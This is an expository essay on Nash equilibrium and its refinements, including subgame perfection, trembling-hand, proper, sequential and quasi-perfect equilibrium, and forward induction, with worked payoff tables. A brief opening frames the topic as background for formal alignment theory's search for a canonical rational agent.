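# Nash Equilibrium Refinements and the Search for One Ideal Rational Agent: Lessons for Formal Alignment Theory

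## What is a Nash equilibrium, and why did theorists want to refine it?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each participant depends on what the others do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash introduced it in 1950. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and some seem unlikely to be what intelligent people would do. From the 1960s to the 1990s, game theorists therefore proposed many refinements, which are extra conditions that rule out some Nash equilibria as unreasonable for rational players. They hoped to arrive at a full account of rational play, but they ended up with many rival definitions and no agreement on which was best.

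Some researchers in formal alignment theory have a similar hope. To help make advanced AI systems safe, the field studies mathematically how they reason and act. These researchers are looking for a canonical agent, a single formal account of ideal rationality that all competent theorists would accept. If capable AI systems tend towards that ideal whatever their design, theorems about it would help people predict and control systems that nobody has built yet.

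### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player from every combination of strategies. A pure strategy specifies what the player does in every situation that could arise. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, players compare strategies by expected payoff, the average weighted by probability.

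The normal form of a game is a table of complete strategies and payoffs. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave this example, with Player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets more from b than from a. If the other plays a, b gives 10 instead of 1, and if the other plays b, it gives −1 instead of −10. Game theorists say that b strictly dominates a. The only equilibrium is for both to play b. Each then loses 1, although each would have gained 1 had both played a, so an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. The best-known game with this structure is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Nash's thesis adviser Albert Tucker devised in 1950 for a talk to psychologists, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues recount in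 *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994).

Weak dominance is a looser relation, in which one strategy never gives a lower payoff than another and sometimes gives a higher one. In another of Nash's examples, both players receive 1 if both play a, and both receive 0 otherwise. Here a weakly dominates b, yet b against b is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching alone. Doubts about the concept began with the paper that set it out, where Nash called this equilibrium a case of instability.

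Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) gives an example in which Player 1 picks Top or Bottom and Player 2 picks Left or Right. The payoffs are (2, 0) for Top and Left, (0, 1) for Top and Right, (0, 1) for Bottom and Left, and (1, 0) for Bottom and Right. In every outcome, one player would have done better by choosing differently. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over pure strategies. If Player 2 plays Left with probability y, Top gives Player 1 an average of 2y and Bottom gives 1 − y, and these are equal when y = 1/3. If Player 1 plays Top with probability x, Left gives Player 2 an average of 1 − x and Right gives x, and these are equal when x = 1/2. With these probabilities, neither player can do better by switching, and the expected payoffs are 2/3 for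 Player 1 and 1/2 for Player 2. Players need not actually randomize, since many game theorists interpret the probabilities as other people's uncertainty about what a player will do.

In symbols, write sᵢ for player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ,

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

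Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize over their strategies. He constructed a continuous transformation that shifts each player's probabilities towards strategies with higher payoffs. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a transformation must leave at least one point unchanged, and at that point no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

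The extensive form is a game written as a tree that shows who moves when and what they know. An information set is a group of decision points that the player on move cannot tell apart. A third example of Nash's makes the idea concrete:

| | Player 2 plays α | Player 2 plays β |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the two players choose at the same time. In the tree, Player 2 has one decision point after a and another after b. Both lie in a single information set because she does not know which one she is at, so she has two pure strategies. If she sees Player 1's move before choosing, each point is its own information set. She then has four pure strategies, because a complete plan must include a response to a and a response to b.

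### A threat that Player 2 would not carry out

The order of moves is where Nash's definition runs into trouble. In a small game from Hillas and Kohlberg, Player 1 can take, which ends the game with payoffs (2, 5), or pass. If he passes, Player 2 sees it and chooses between Left, with payoffs (4, 1), and Right, with payoffs (0, 0). The normal form is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Take** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
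| **Pass** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Pass with Left is an equilibrium because Player 1 would drop from 4 to 2 by taking, and Player 2 would drop from 1 to 0 by playing Right. Take with Right is also an equilibrium. Player 1 would drop from 2 to 0 by passing, and Player 2 gets 5 under either plan because her turn never comes. The other two cells are not equilibria, since Player 1 would switch to Pass from Take with Left, and either player would switch from Pass with Right. Player 2 can also mix. As long as she plays Left with probability 1/2 or less, Player 1 still does best to take, so these mixed equilibria lead to the same outcome, (2, 5).

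The equilibrium of Take with Right depends on a threat. Player 2 in effect announces that if Player 1 passes, she will choose Right and leave them both with nothing. But if he did pass, she would choose Left, because it gives her 1 instead of 0. Player 1 can foresee this, so he should pass and get 4. Nash's condition does not exclude the threat because Right is an off-path move, one that should never occur if everyone follows the equilibrium, so planning it does not lower Player 2's expected payoff. Hillas and Kohlberg credit the economist Reinhard Selten with the key observation, in 1965, that two irrational beliefs can make each other look rational. Here, Player 1 chooses Take because he believes Player 2 would choose Right, and she can plan Right without loss because she believes he will choose Take.

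Player 2 could make her threat real by binding herself in advance, if the circumstances allowed it, but that commitment would be an earlier move, and the tree should include it. John Harsanyi, who shared the Nobel prize with Nash and Selten, defined non-cooperative games in the 1994 seminar as those in which nobody can make enforceable agreements or irrevocable threats. Nash had already remarked in his work on bargaining that a threatener would generally not want to carry out the threat for its own sake.

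Econlib, an online economics library, describes the same pattern in Selten's case of a chain store that threatens a price war against any firm entering its markets. If the newcomer believes the threat and stays out, both firms are in equilibrium. But once the newcomer enters, a price war would cost the chain more than it is worth.

### One rational assessment for everybody

Unreasonable equilibria mattered because theorists wanted more than a rough description of behaviour. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book brought game theory to economists, sought complete mathematical principles of rational behaviour, and insisted that these should also cover play against irrational people. For two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, they advised choosing the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no forecast of the opponent. For other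 games they relied on coalitions and agreements, and so did not achieve a general account, as Giocoli (2004) points out in *Nash Equilibrium*. Nash's concept covers every finite game without coalitions, but it requires each player to anticipate correctly what the others will do.

Nash described two ways players might come to have correct expectations, in a section of his doctoral thesis that he left out of the published paper. In the first, large populations play the same game repeatedly and learn from experience. In the second, rational people play only once. Nash asked what a "rational" prediction of their behaviour would be, and required that it be unique, that the players be able to deduce it, and that knowing it give none of them a reason to depart from it. The refinement programme grew out of this idea of a single rational prediction.

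Hillas and Kohlberg call their version the rational assessment hypothesis. They suppose that in any game, all rational decision makers share one assessment of the players' choices, meaning a set of probabilities for what each player will do. The supporting idea, from Harsanyi, is that people with the same information should form the same beliefs, and that players who know only the rules of the game have the same information.

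Nash equilibrium follows in a few steps. Suppose the shared assessment gives some positive probability to Player 2's using a strategy s. Player 2 is rational and holds the shared assessment of Player 1, so she uses only strategies that maximise her payoff against it. Everyone can work this out, so if s did not maximise her payoff, they would give it probability zero, which contradicts the supposition. Every strategy with positive probability is therefore a best reply to the assessment of the other players, which is Nash's condition. The derivation also needs the written game to include everything the players know. Robert Aumann showed that if the players may observe further random events, the hypothesis leads to a wider class of outcomes, the correlated equilibria, in which one player's choice can carry information about another's.

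The argument depends mostly on this hypothesis. Without it, theorists can assume only that players are rational, know each other to be rational, and so on. In Nash's game with a, b, α and β, those assumptions don't rule out any outcome. Player 1 may play b because he expects β, while Player 2 plays α because she expects a. Both reason correctly from their own expectations, yet they end up with payoffs of −4 and −1.

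The derivation is also conditional. It assumes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, that a satisfactory theory of rational play exists, and deduces what that theory must be like without showing that there is one. This makes multiple equilibria a serious problem. The game just mentioned has an equilibrium at a with α, another at b with β, and a third in mixed strategies. All three meet Nash's condition, so the condition cannot explain why rational people would reach the same assessment. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, asks how a rational prediction can be unique in such a game. Multiple equilibria cause no such problem in two-person zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Nash called games with this property solvable. Neither the game with a, b, α and β nor the threat game is solvable. In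 the threat game, Take belongs to one equilibrium and Left to another, but together they are not an equilibrium.

### Refinement and selection

A game with several equilibria can raise two problems. Some of the equilibria may be unreasonable, and refinement aims to rule those out. There may also be too many, so equilibrium selection chooses exactly one from those that remain. The threat game needs only refinement, because ruling out Take with Right leaves a single equilibrium.

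Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate the difference with a game in which two players get 10 each if they coordinate on one option, 1 each if they coordinate on another, and 0 if they fail to match. They accept the poorer equilibrium as fully self-enforcing, even though settling on it seems perverse, because a player who expects the other to choose the poorer option loses by choosing anything else. Discarding this equilibrium requires a theory of selection, such as the one Harsanyi and Selten published in 1988. Choosing an equilibrium is harder still in Nash's game with a, b, α and β, since Player 1 prefers one pure equilibrium and Player 2 prefers the other.

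Selection cannot replace refinement either. A simple rule would be to pick the equilibrium with the largest total payoff, assuming different people's payoffs can be added at all. In the threat game, that rule picks Take with Right (total 7) over Pass with Left (total 5).

Theorists did not fully agree on what made an equilibrium unreasonable. Selten found the fault in players' plans for parts of the game tree that play never reaches. Roger Myerson, who proposed his own refinement in 1978, worked with normal-form games, which have no unreached parts, and wrote of equilibria that conflict with intuition about the outcome. In the threat game, two different principles rule out Take with Right. One is backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of the game and assuming that players will choose rationally from each point onward. The other is admissibility, the requirement that players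 never use a weakly dominated strategy. Right is weakly dominated because Left never gives Player 2 a lower payoff and gives her a higher one if Player 1 passes. Since both principles give the same result in this simple case, it gave theorists little help in deciding which to apply to harder ones.

### Timeline

Harsanyi, Nash and Selten shared the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for their analysis of equilibria in non-cooperative games. Most of the main proposals for refining Nash equilibrium had already been published by then.

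| Year | Theorists | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Nash | Nash equilibrium |
| 1953 | Kuhn | Extensive form with perfect recall |
| 1965 | Selten | Subgame perfect equilibrium |
| 1967–68 | Harsanyi | Games of incomplete information |
| 1975 | Selten | Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium |
| 1978 | Myerson | Proper equilibrium |
| 1982 | Kreps and Wilson | Sequential equilibrium |
| 1984 | Bernheim; Pearce | Rationalizability |
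| 1986 | Kohlberg and Mertens | Strategic stability |
| 1987 | Cho and Kreps; Banks and Sobel | Intuitive criterion; divine equilibrium |
| 1988 | Harsanyi and Selten | General theory of equilibrium selection |
| 1995 | Aumann and Brandenburger | Epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium |

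## How do refinements based on backward induction work, and where do they disagree?

In the threat game, backward induction and admissibility rule out the same equilibrium. They come apart in a slightly larger game from Hillas and Kohlberg. Player 1 can choose Out, which ends the game with payoffs (5, 4), or In. After In, both players choose at the same time, Player 1 between Up and Down and Player 2 between Left, Centre and Right:

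| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| **In, then Up** | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| **In, then Down** | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

No strategy here dominates another, so admissibility excludes nothing. In one equilibrium, Player 1 chooses Out while Player 2 plans to mix Left and Centre equally. Going In would then earn Player 1 only 4 with Up or 3.5 with Down, so he prefers the 5 from Out. But the play that follows In is itself a game, and Player 2's plan is not part of any equilibrium of that game. Those equilibria give Player 1 8, 7 or 6, so he should go In if he expects the players to reach any of them.

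### Subgame perfection

Selten's first refinement, from 1965, generalizes this reasoning. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single decision point, contains everything that can follow it, and does not split any information set. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

To find a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a theorist starts with the smallest subgames at the end of the tree, replaces each with the payoffs of one of its equilibria, and works back to the beginning. Suppose Player 1 can stop, with payoffs (2, 5), or continue. Player 2 can then stop, with payoffs (0, 0), or continue, after which Player 1 chooses between (4, 1) and (−1, −1). Player 1 would choose (4, 1) at the end, so Player 2 compares 1 with 0 and continues. Player 1 therefore compares 4 with 2 and continues at the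 start. This excludes the equilibrium in which Player 1 stops immediately because Player 2 plans to stop. Admissibility alone would not exclude it, since stopping would be Player 2's best choice if Player 1 were going to choose (−1, −1).

Every finite game tree has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium, and if players always see all earlier moves, there is exactly one for almost all payoffs. All refinements based on backward induction assume, in some form, that a player should still expect rational choices from someone who has just made an irrational one. Theorists disagree about whether this assumption is justified.

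### Trembling-hand perfection

Subgame perfection has little force when players cannot see earlier moves, because few parts of the tree then count as subgames. Selten illustrated the gap in 1975 with a game for three. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom. After Bottom, Player 2 can play Right, which ends the game with 1 for everyone, or Left. Player 3 moves after Top and also after Bottom and Left, without knowing which of the two has happened:

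| | Player 3 plays Up | Player 3 plays Down |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| **Bottom, then Left** | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |

Top, Right and Down form an equilibrium. Player 1 gets 3 and would get 1 from Bottom, Player 3 gets 2 and would get 0 from Up, and Player 2 never moves. But if Player 2 did get to move, she would get 4 from Left and only 1 from Right. Her plan to play Right is as unreasonable as the threat in the earlier game, yet the equilibrium is subgame perfect because her decision does not start a subgame. Player 3's information set also contains the point after Top.

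Selten's remedy was to ensure that play could reach every part of the tree. In a passage quoted in van Damme's *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991), Selten conceded that absolutely rational players make no mistakes, and proposed treating complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality. At each information set, a player has a small, independent probability of a lapse, or tremble, in which every available move has some chance of occurring. A set of strategies is a perfect equilibrium if it is the limit of equilibria of such disturbed games as the probability of trembles shrinks to zero. Equivalently, some sequence of strategies that give every move positive probability must converge to the equilibrium, with each player's equilibrium choice at each information set being a best reply to every member of the sequence.

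In the three-player game, suppose Player 1 intends Top but slips to Bottom with probability ε. Player 2's plan now affects her expected payoff. If Player 3 nearly always plays Down, Left earns Player 2 close to 4 once she moves, so she will not intend Right, and the equilibrium fails.

An equilibrium counts as perfect if it is robust to at least one suitable sequence of trembles. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2* of an MIT course on game theory, shows why theorists did not require robustness to every sequence. In some games, no single equilibrium meets that requirement.

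Selten's test gives different results for a tree and for the corresponding normal form. In the normal form, a perfect equilibrium never includes a weakly dominated strategy, because the trembles give every combination of opposing strategies some probability, so the dominating strategy earns strictly more. With two players, the perfect equilibria are exactly those in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. To apply the test to a tree, theorists treat each information set as a separate player, or agent, with the original player's payoffs but no control over the other agents. They call the resulting table the agent normal form.

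The two versions can disagree, as van Damme shows with a game in which Player 1 chooses Out or In, and after In both players move at the same time. One payoff in his example can vary, and here it is 2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **In, then Top** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **In, then Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

In the tree, Player 1 does better with Top than with Bottom whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 therefore expects Top and plays Left, so Player 1 goes In and gets 3. In the normal form, Out with Right is also a perfect equilibrium. Suppose Player 1 intends Out but plays Bottom by mistake with probability ε and Top with probability ε². These mistakes give Player 2 an expected payoff of 2ε if she plays Right and only ε + ε² if she plays Left. Right is therefore her best reply, and Out is Player 1's best reply to Right.

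Player 1 would never deliberately choose Bottom, because Out always gives him a higher payoff. Without Bottom in the game, Left weakly dominates Right, and Out with Right is no longer perfect. Including Bottom therefore enlarges the set of perfect equilibria, even though a strictly dominated strategy should not affect what rational players do.

### Proper equilibrium

Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, proposed a stricter test to remove such defects. His main example adds a third strategy to Nash's game in which both players receive 1 if both play a, and 0 otherwise:

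| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b | Player 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **Player 1 plays c** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

The game has three pure-strategy equilibria: both players choose a, both choose b, or both choose c. Perfection excludes the last, because b weakly dominates c. In Nash's original game, perfection also excluded both players choosing b. With c added, a no longer dominates b, because against c, a loses 9 and b loses only 7.

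Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, works out what happens with equal trembles. Suppose the opponent intends b but plays a with probability ε and c with probability ε. The expected payoffs are then:

- from a: ε − 9ε = −8ε
- from b: −7ε
- from c: −9ε − 7(1 − 2ε) − 7ε = −7 − 2ε

Since b gives the highest payoff, both players choosing b is a perfect equilibrium. This result depends on the opponent being as likely to slip to c as to a. Yet against someone who nearly always plays b, slipping to c lowers a player's payoff by about 7, while slipping to a lowers it by almost nothing. Myerson reasoned that people try harder to avoid mistakes that lose them more.

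In his definition, a profile of mixed strategies is ε-proper if every pure strategy has positive probability and, whenever one pure strategy earns a player less than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. In the example, if the opponent slips to a with probability p, the probability of a slip to c is at most εp. Playing a instead of b gains 1 against a and loses 2 against c, so the net advantage is at least p(1 − 2ε), which is positive for small ε. Each player would therefore switch to a, and the only proper equilibrium is the one in which both play a.

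Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium, but he did not explain why worse mistakes should be so much rarer. Wolitzky points out that extra care would make them less likely, but that there is no reason for their probability relative to lesser mistakes to shrink to zero. Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2012), in *A Strategic Foundation for Proper Equilibrium*, raise the same objection and propose a model in which nobody makes mistakes. Each action has a small probability ε of being unavailable, so players rank all their actions in advance. A player takes the first choice with probability 1 − ε, the second with probability ε(1 − ε), and the third with probability ε²(1 − ε). A sensible player ranks better actions higher, so each step down the ranking makes an action rarer by a factor of ε. With two players, this procedure yields exactly the proper equilibria, but with three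 or more it can yield fewer, so it does not justify every proper equilibrium.

### Sequential equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, used players' beliefs to evaluate moves in unreached parts of the tree. For example, suppose Player 1 has a second way to pass in the threat game. One way gives (5, 1) if Player 2 plays Left, the other gives (4, 1), and Right gives (0, 0) after either. If Player 2 cannot tell how he passed, there are no subgames to examine. But Left earns her 1 and Right earns her 0 whatever she believes about how he passed, so she should play Left.

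In general the best choice depends on where in an information set the player thinks she is. Kreps and Wilson therefore defined an equilibrium as a pair, consisting of strategies and a system of beliefs that assigns probabilities to the decision points in every information set. The pair must meet two conditions. Sequential rationality means that at each information set the player maximises expected payoff, given the beliefs there and the strategies that everyone will follow from then on. Consistency concerns the beliefs themselves. There must be a sequence of strategies sᵏ that give every move positive probability and converge to the equilibrium, such that the belief in each point x of an information set h is

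μ(x) = lim P(x | sᵏ) / P(h | sᵏ) as k → ∞,

where P is the probability of reaching the point or the set.

At information sets that play reaches, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. At other information sets, beliefs depend on the relative probabilities of the trembles. If Player 1's mistakes lead to one point with probability ε and to another with probability ε², the belief in the first is 1/(1 + ε), which tends to 1 as ε goes to 0. Wolitzky singles out two strong assumptions in the formula, that trembles are independent across players and information sets and that all players agree on how likely each unexpected move is. Many applied models use looser concepts under the name perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and the loosest of these can allow equilibria that are not even subgame perfect.

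Kreps and Wilson wanted a more intuitive basis for consistency than a limit of trembles. They imagined a player who reaches an unexpected information set, forms a new hypothesis about the strategies that led there, and uses Bayes' rule to derive beliefs from it. Beliefs that a player could form this way are called structurally consistent. Kreps and Wilson claimed that all consistent beliefs are structurally consistent, but *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) showed that some are not.

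Beliefs derived from small mistakes may not fit any single hypothesis about how the players chose. Suppose Players 1 and 2 each choose Stay or Leave, and both stay in equilibrium. Player 3 moves only if at least one of them leaves, and does not learn who did. If each leaves by mistake with independent probability ε, the probability that only Player 1 left is ε(1 − ε), the same as for Player 2, while the probability that both left is ε². As ε approaches zero, Player 3 comes to believe that exactly one of them left, and that it is equally likely to be either. No single hypothesis in which the two leave independently, with probabilities p and q, produces these beliefs. Ruling out that both left requires pq = 0, so one of them never leaves, and Player 3 would have to be certain that the other one left.

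Kreps and Ramey also found a game in which no sequential equilibrium has structurally consistent beliefs. They criticized sequential rationality too, because a player who concludes from past moves that the others have not been following the equilibrium has little reason to assume that they will follow it from now on.

Most of the replies gave up the hypothesis-forming story and kept consistency. Van Damme argued that reassessing a game halfway through conflicts with the assumption that rational players have thought through every contingency beforehand. In the 1990s, Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny gave consistency a new foundation by assuming that players are so certain of their assessment that watching the same situation play out elsewhere would not change it. On this view, a surprising move is a rare event drawn from fixed odds and gives no reason to revise them. Kohlberg himself, writing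 with Hillas, finds that this foundation makes consistency far more natural than Kreps and Ramey had suggested. But it assumes that players learn nothing about each other's strategies from a surprise, which a sceptic would dispute.

The definition is also hard to use beyond finite games, because no strategy can give positive probability to each of a continuum of actions. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) proposes a condition on off-path beliefs that avoids both this restriction and the need to choose a single arbitrary belief system.

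### Quasi-perfect equilibrium

Selten's trembles affect a player's own future moves as well as other players', which leads to odd results. In van Damme's example, Player 1 can make a decision himself or hand it to Player 2. The good choice gives payoffs of (1, 1) if Player 1 makes it and (1, 2) if Player 2 does, while the bad choice gives (0, 0) in either case. Player 1 guarantees himself 1 by keeping the decision and choosing well, but could get either 1 or 0 by handing it over, so handing it over is weakly dominated. Handing it over is still part of a perfect equilibrium of the game tree, because Player 1 may think he is more likely to tremble than Player 2 is.

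In 1984 van Damme defined quasi-perfect equilibrium to exclude this. At each information set, a player chooses a best reply to the other players' trembles while assuming his own later moves will go as planned. The trembles then represent slight uncertainty about the other players instead of a flaw in the player himself. In the example, Player 1 keeps the decision.

Jean-François Mertens found a game in which the conflict is complete. Two players who agree on how to make a social decision vote on which of them should make it. If they vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the good decision is made automatically. If both vote for themselves, a coin toss determines who decides. The person who decides does not learn whether they were chosen by vote or by coin toss. Each player gets 10 from the good decision. After a bad one, the player who made it gets 0 and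 the other gets 1.

Admissibility favours voting for oneself. If a player intends to make the good decision and the other player votes for him, the result is good however he votes. If she votes for herself, he has a half chance of making the decision if he votes for himself and no chance if he votes for her. Voting for himself and deciding well therefore weakly dominates voting for her, and in the only admissible equilibrium both players vote for themselves and decide well.

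Now suppose the players tremble when they decide, with error probabilities d₁ and d₂, where d₁ is at least as large as d₂. Player 1 loses 10 from his own error and 9 from Player 2's. If she votes for herself, he loses 5d₁ + 4.5d₂ on average by voting for himself and 9d₂, which is less, by voting for her. If she votes for him, he loses 10d₁ on average by voting for himself and nothing by voting for her. He should therefore vote for her with certainty. Since one player must be at least as error-prone as the other, at least one player votes for the other in every perfect equilibrium of the tree, and none of these equilibria is admissible.

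Both methods lead to the good decision and payoffs of (10, 10), so they differ only in the votes. But the example shows that two principles that each seem to follow from rationality can imply incompatible strategies. Quasi-perfect equilibrium selects the admissible strategy here, and Mertens considered this concept the right mixture of admissibility and backward induction.

### Which concept implies which

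"Perfect equilibrium" can mean perfect in the game tree or perfect in the normal form, so the table lists the two separately.

| Concept | Implies | Does not imply |
|---|---|---|
| Subgame perfect | Nash | Sequential |
| Sequential | Subgame perfect | Admissible |
| Perfect in the tree | Sequential | Admissible |
| Perfect in the normal form | Admissible | Subgame perfect |
| Quasi-perfect | Sequential; perfect in the normal form | Perfect in the tree |
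| Proper | Perfect in the normal form; quasi-perfect in every tree with that normal form | Perfect in the tree |

The last entry contradicts a statement in Wolitzky's slides that proper equilibria are also perfect in the agent normal form. Proper equilibria must be admissible, but Mertens's game has no admissible equilibrium that is perfect in the agent normal form, so it is a counterexample.

In any given tree, the sequential and perfect equilibrium strategies coincide except for a negligible set of payoffs, according to a theorem that Hillas and Kohlberg credit to Kreps and Wilson and to Lawrence Blume and William Zame. Sequential equilibrium requires a choice to be optimal only in the limit, as the trembles vanish, while perfection requires it to be optimal along the way, so the two differ only when there are ties. In Nash's game, b against b is sequential, but any tremble towards a breaks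 the tie between the two strategies. Ties are not always accidental, however, and in the voting game they come from the natural assumption that a good decision is worth the same whoever makes it.

Van Damme's 1984 theorem links proper equilibrium to quasi-perfect equilibrium. It matters because it recovers backward induction without using a game tree. Suppose that one move at an information set is best and another is not. Any complete strategy containing the worse move earns strictly less than the same strategy with the best move in its place. Properness makes the lower-earning strategy far less likely to be played than the higher-earning one, so the worse move's probability goes to zero in the limit.

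Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1997), in *How Proper Is Sequential Equilibrium*, proved conversely that an equilibrium is proper if a single sequence of trembles supports it as quasi-perfect in every tree with a given normal form. Hillas (1996), in *Perfect and Proper Equilibria*, showed that this is false if the trembles can differ between trees. In his counterexample, Player 2 prefers both W and X to Y, so properness requires Y to be much less likely than either. But in a tree where she first accepts or refuses W and then chooses between X and Y, she can play W with probability ε² and Y with the larger probability ε.

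### One set of payoffs, two trees

Ties cannot explain a further disagreement, which arises when the same concept gives different answers for two trees that seem strategically identical. Hillas and Kohlberg use these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Middle** | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

In one tree, Player 1 chooses among all three options at once. If he does not choose Top, Player 2 moves without knowing whether he chose Middle or Bottom. Top with Left is a sequential equilibrium in this tree. If Player 1 chooses Bottom by mistake with probability ε and Middle with probability ε², Player 2 believes he chose Bottom and plays Left, so Player 1 does best to choose Top.

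In the other tree, Player 1 first decides between Top and going on, and if he goes on, he chooses between Middle and Bottom. Player 2 has the same information as before. But his choice between Middle and Bottom now begins a subgame, in which Middle gives him a higher payoff than Bottom whatever she does. She must therefore expect Middle and play Right, so he gets 4 by going on and never plays Top in a sequential equilibrium of this tree. Perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium give the same conflicting results for the two trees, and small changes to the payoffs would not remove the conflict.

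Properness is defined on the normal form, so it gives the same answer for both trees. Bottom always earns Player 1 less than Middle, so Player 1 must play it with much lower probability. Player 2 therefore plays Right, and Player 1 chooses Middle.

Selten and others thought that the two trees could have different solutions, because reducing a tree to its normal form loses information that matters. Hillas and Kohlberg reply that a player who had to plan everything in advance would weigh the same considerations as one who decides along the way, so the solution should not depend on how someone draws the game. They can also argue that Player 2 would naturally infer that Player 1 chose Middle, because Player 1 gave up a certain 3 and could hope to do better with Middle but never with Bottom.

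## What is forward induction, and why did it yield rival tests?

The inference that Player 1 must have chosen Middle, because he gave up a certain 3, is an example of forward induction. This means interpreting an unexpected earlier move as a rational choice whenever possible. Refinements based on backward induction restrict what players expect from later moves, but they let a player treat a surprising earlier move as a mistake. During the 1980s, several theorists concluded that this was too permissive. They agreed that players should look for a reason behind a surprising move, but disagreed about how much players may infer from it.

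### An outside option

The standard example comes from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, and Hillas and Kohlberg retell it. Player 1 can stay out, which gives payoffs (2, 5), or go in. After In, both players choose at the same time:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **In, then Up** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **In, then Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

If Player 1 chooses In, the players face a coordination game with two pure equilibria, Up with Left and Down with Right. If both expect Down with Right, Player 1 would get only 1 by going in, so he stays out. This is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

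Suppose Player 2 expects Player 1 to choose Out, but he goes in, giving up a certain payoff of 2. Down would give him at most 1. Only Up could give him more than 2, since it yields 4 if she plays Left. She should therefore expect Up and play Left. Player 1 can foresee this, so he goes in and gets 4.

Refinements based on trembles don't capture the forward induction argument. Using a nearly identical game, van Damme shows that even proper equilibrium allows Player 1 to stay out. If Player 2 plans to play Right, Player 1 gets 1 from going in and playing Down, but 0 from going in and playing Up. Down is then the smaller mistake, so properness makes it much more likely than Up, and Right is Player 2's best reply to Down.

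Van Damme also points out that the inference requires the same person to make both of Player 1's moves. If one agent decides whether to go in and another chooses between Up and Down, the first decision carries no information about the second, and staying out is sensible. The agent normal form splits players in this way.

Deleting dominated strategies leads to the same result as forward induction. Out strictly dominates going in and playing Down. Once that strategy is deleted, Left weakly dominates Right, and once Right is deleted, Player 1 does best to go in and play Up. Hillas and Kohlberg also derive this result from backward induction combined with invariance.

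### Beer or quiche

Most of the work on forward induction concerned signalling games. In these, a sender has private information, called his type, and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees the signal but not the type and then acts. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, gave the best-known example. The sender is surly with probability 90% and a wimp with probability 10%. He has beer or quiche for breakfast, and the receiver sees which he has and then decides whether to challenge him to a duel.

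Cho and Kreps give the sender 1 point for the breakfast he prefers, which is beer if he is surly and quiche if he is a wimp. He gets 2 more if he avoids the duel. The receiver gets 1 for fighting a wimp or for leaving a surly sender alone, and 0 otherwise. The table lists the sender's payoff first:

| | Duel | No duel |
|---|---|---|
| **Surly, beer** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Surly, quiche** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
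| **Wimp, beer** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Wimp, quiche** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

The receiver wants to fight only if she thinks the sender is at least as likely to be a wimp as not. The types cannot simply choose their favourite breakfasts, because she would then fight anyone who ate quiche, and the wimp would get 1 when he could get 2 by drinking beer. The game has two pooling equilibria, in which both types send the same signal:

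- Both types drink beer. The receiver learns nothing from this and does not fight, but she would fight a sender who ate quiche. The surly type gets 3 and the wimp gets 2.
- Both types eat quiche. The receiver does not fight, but she would fight a sender who drank beer. The surly type gets 2 and the wimp gets 3.

Both are sequential equilibria. The receiver never sees the other breakfast, so nothing prevents her from believing that only a wimp would choose it.

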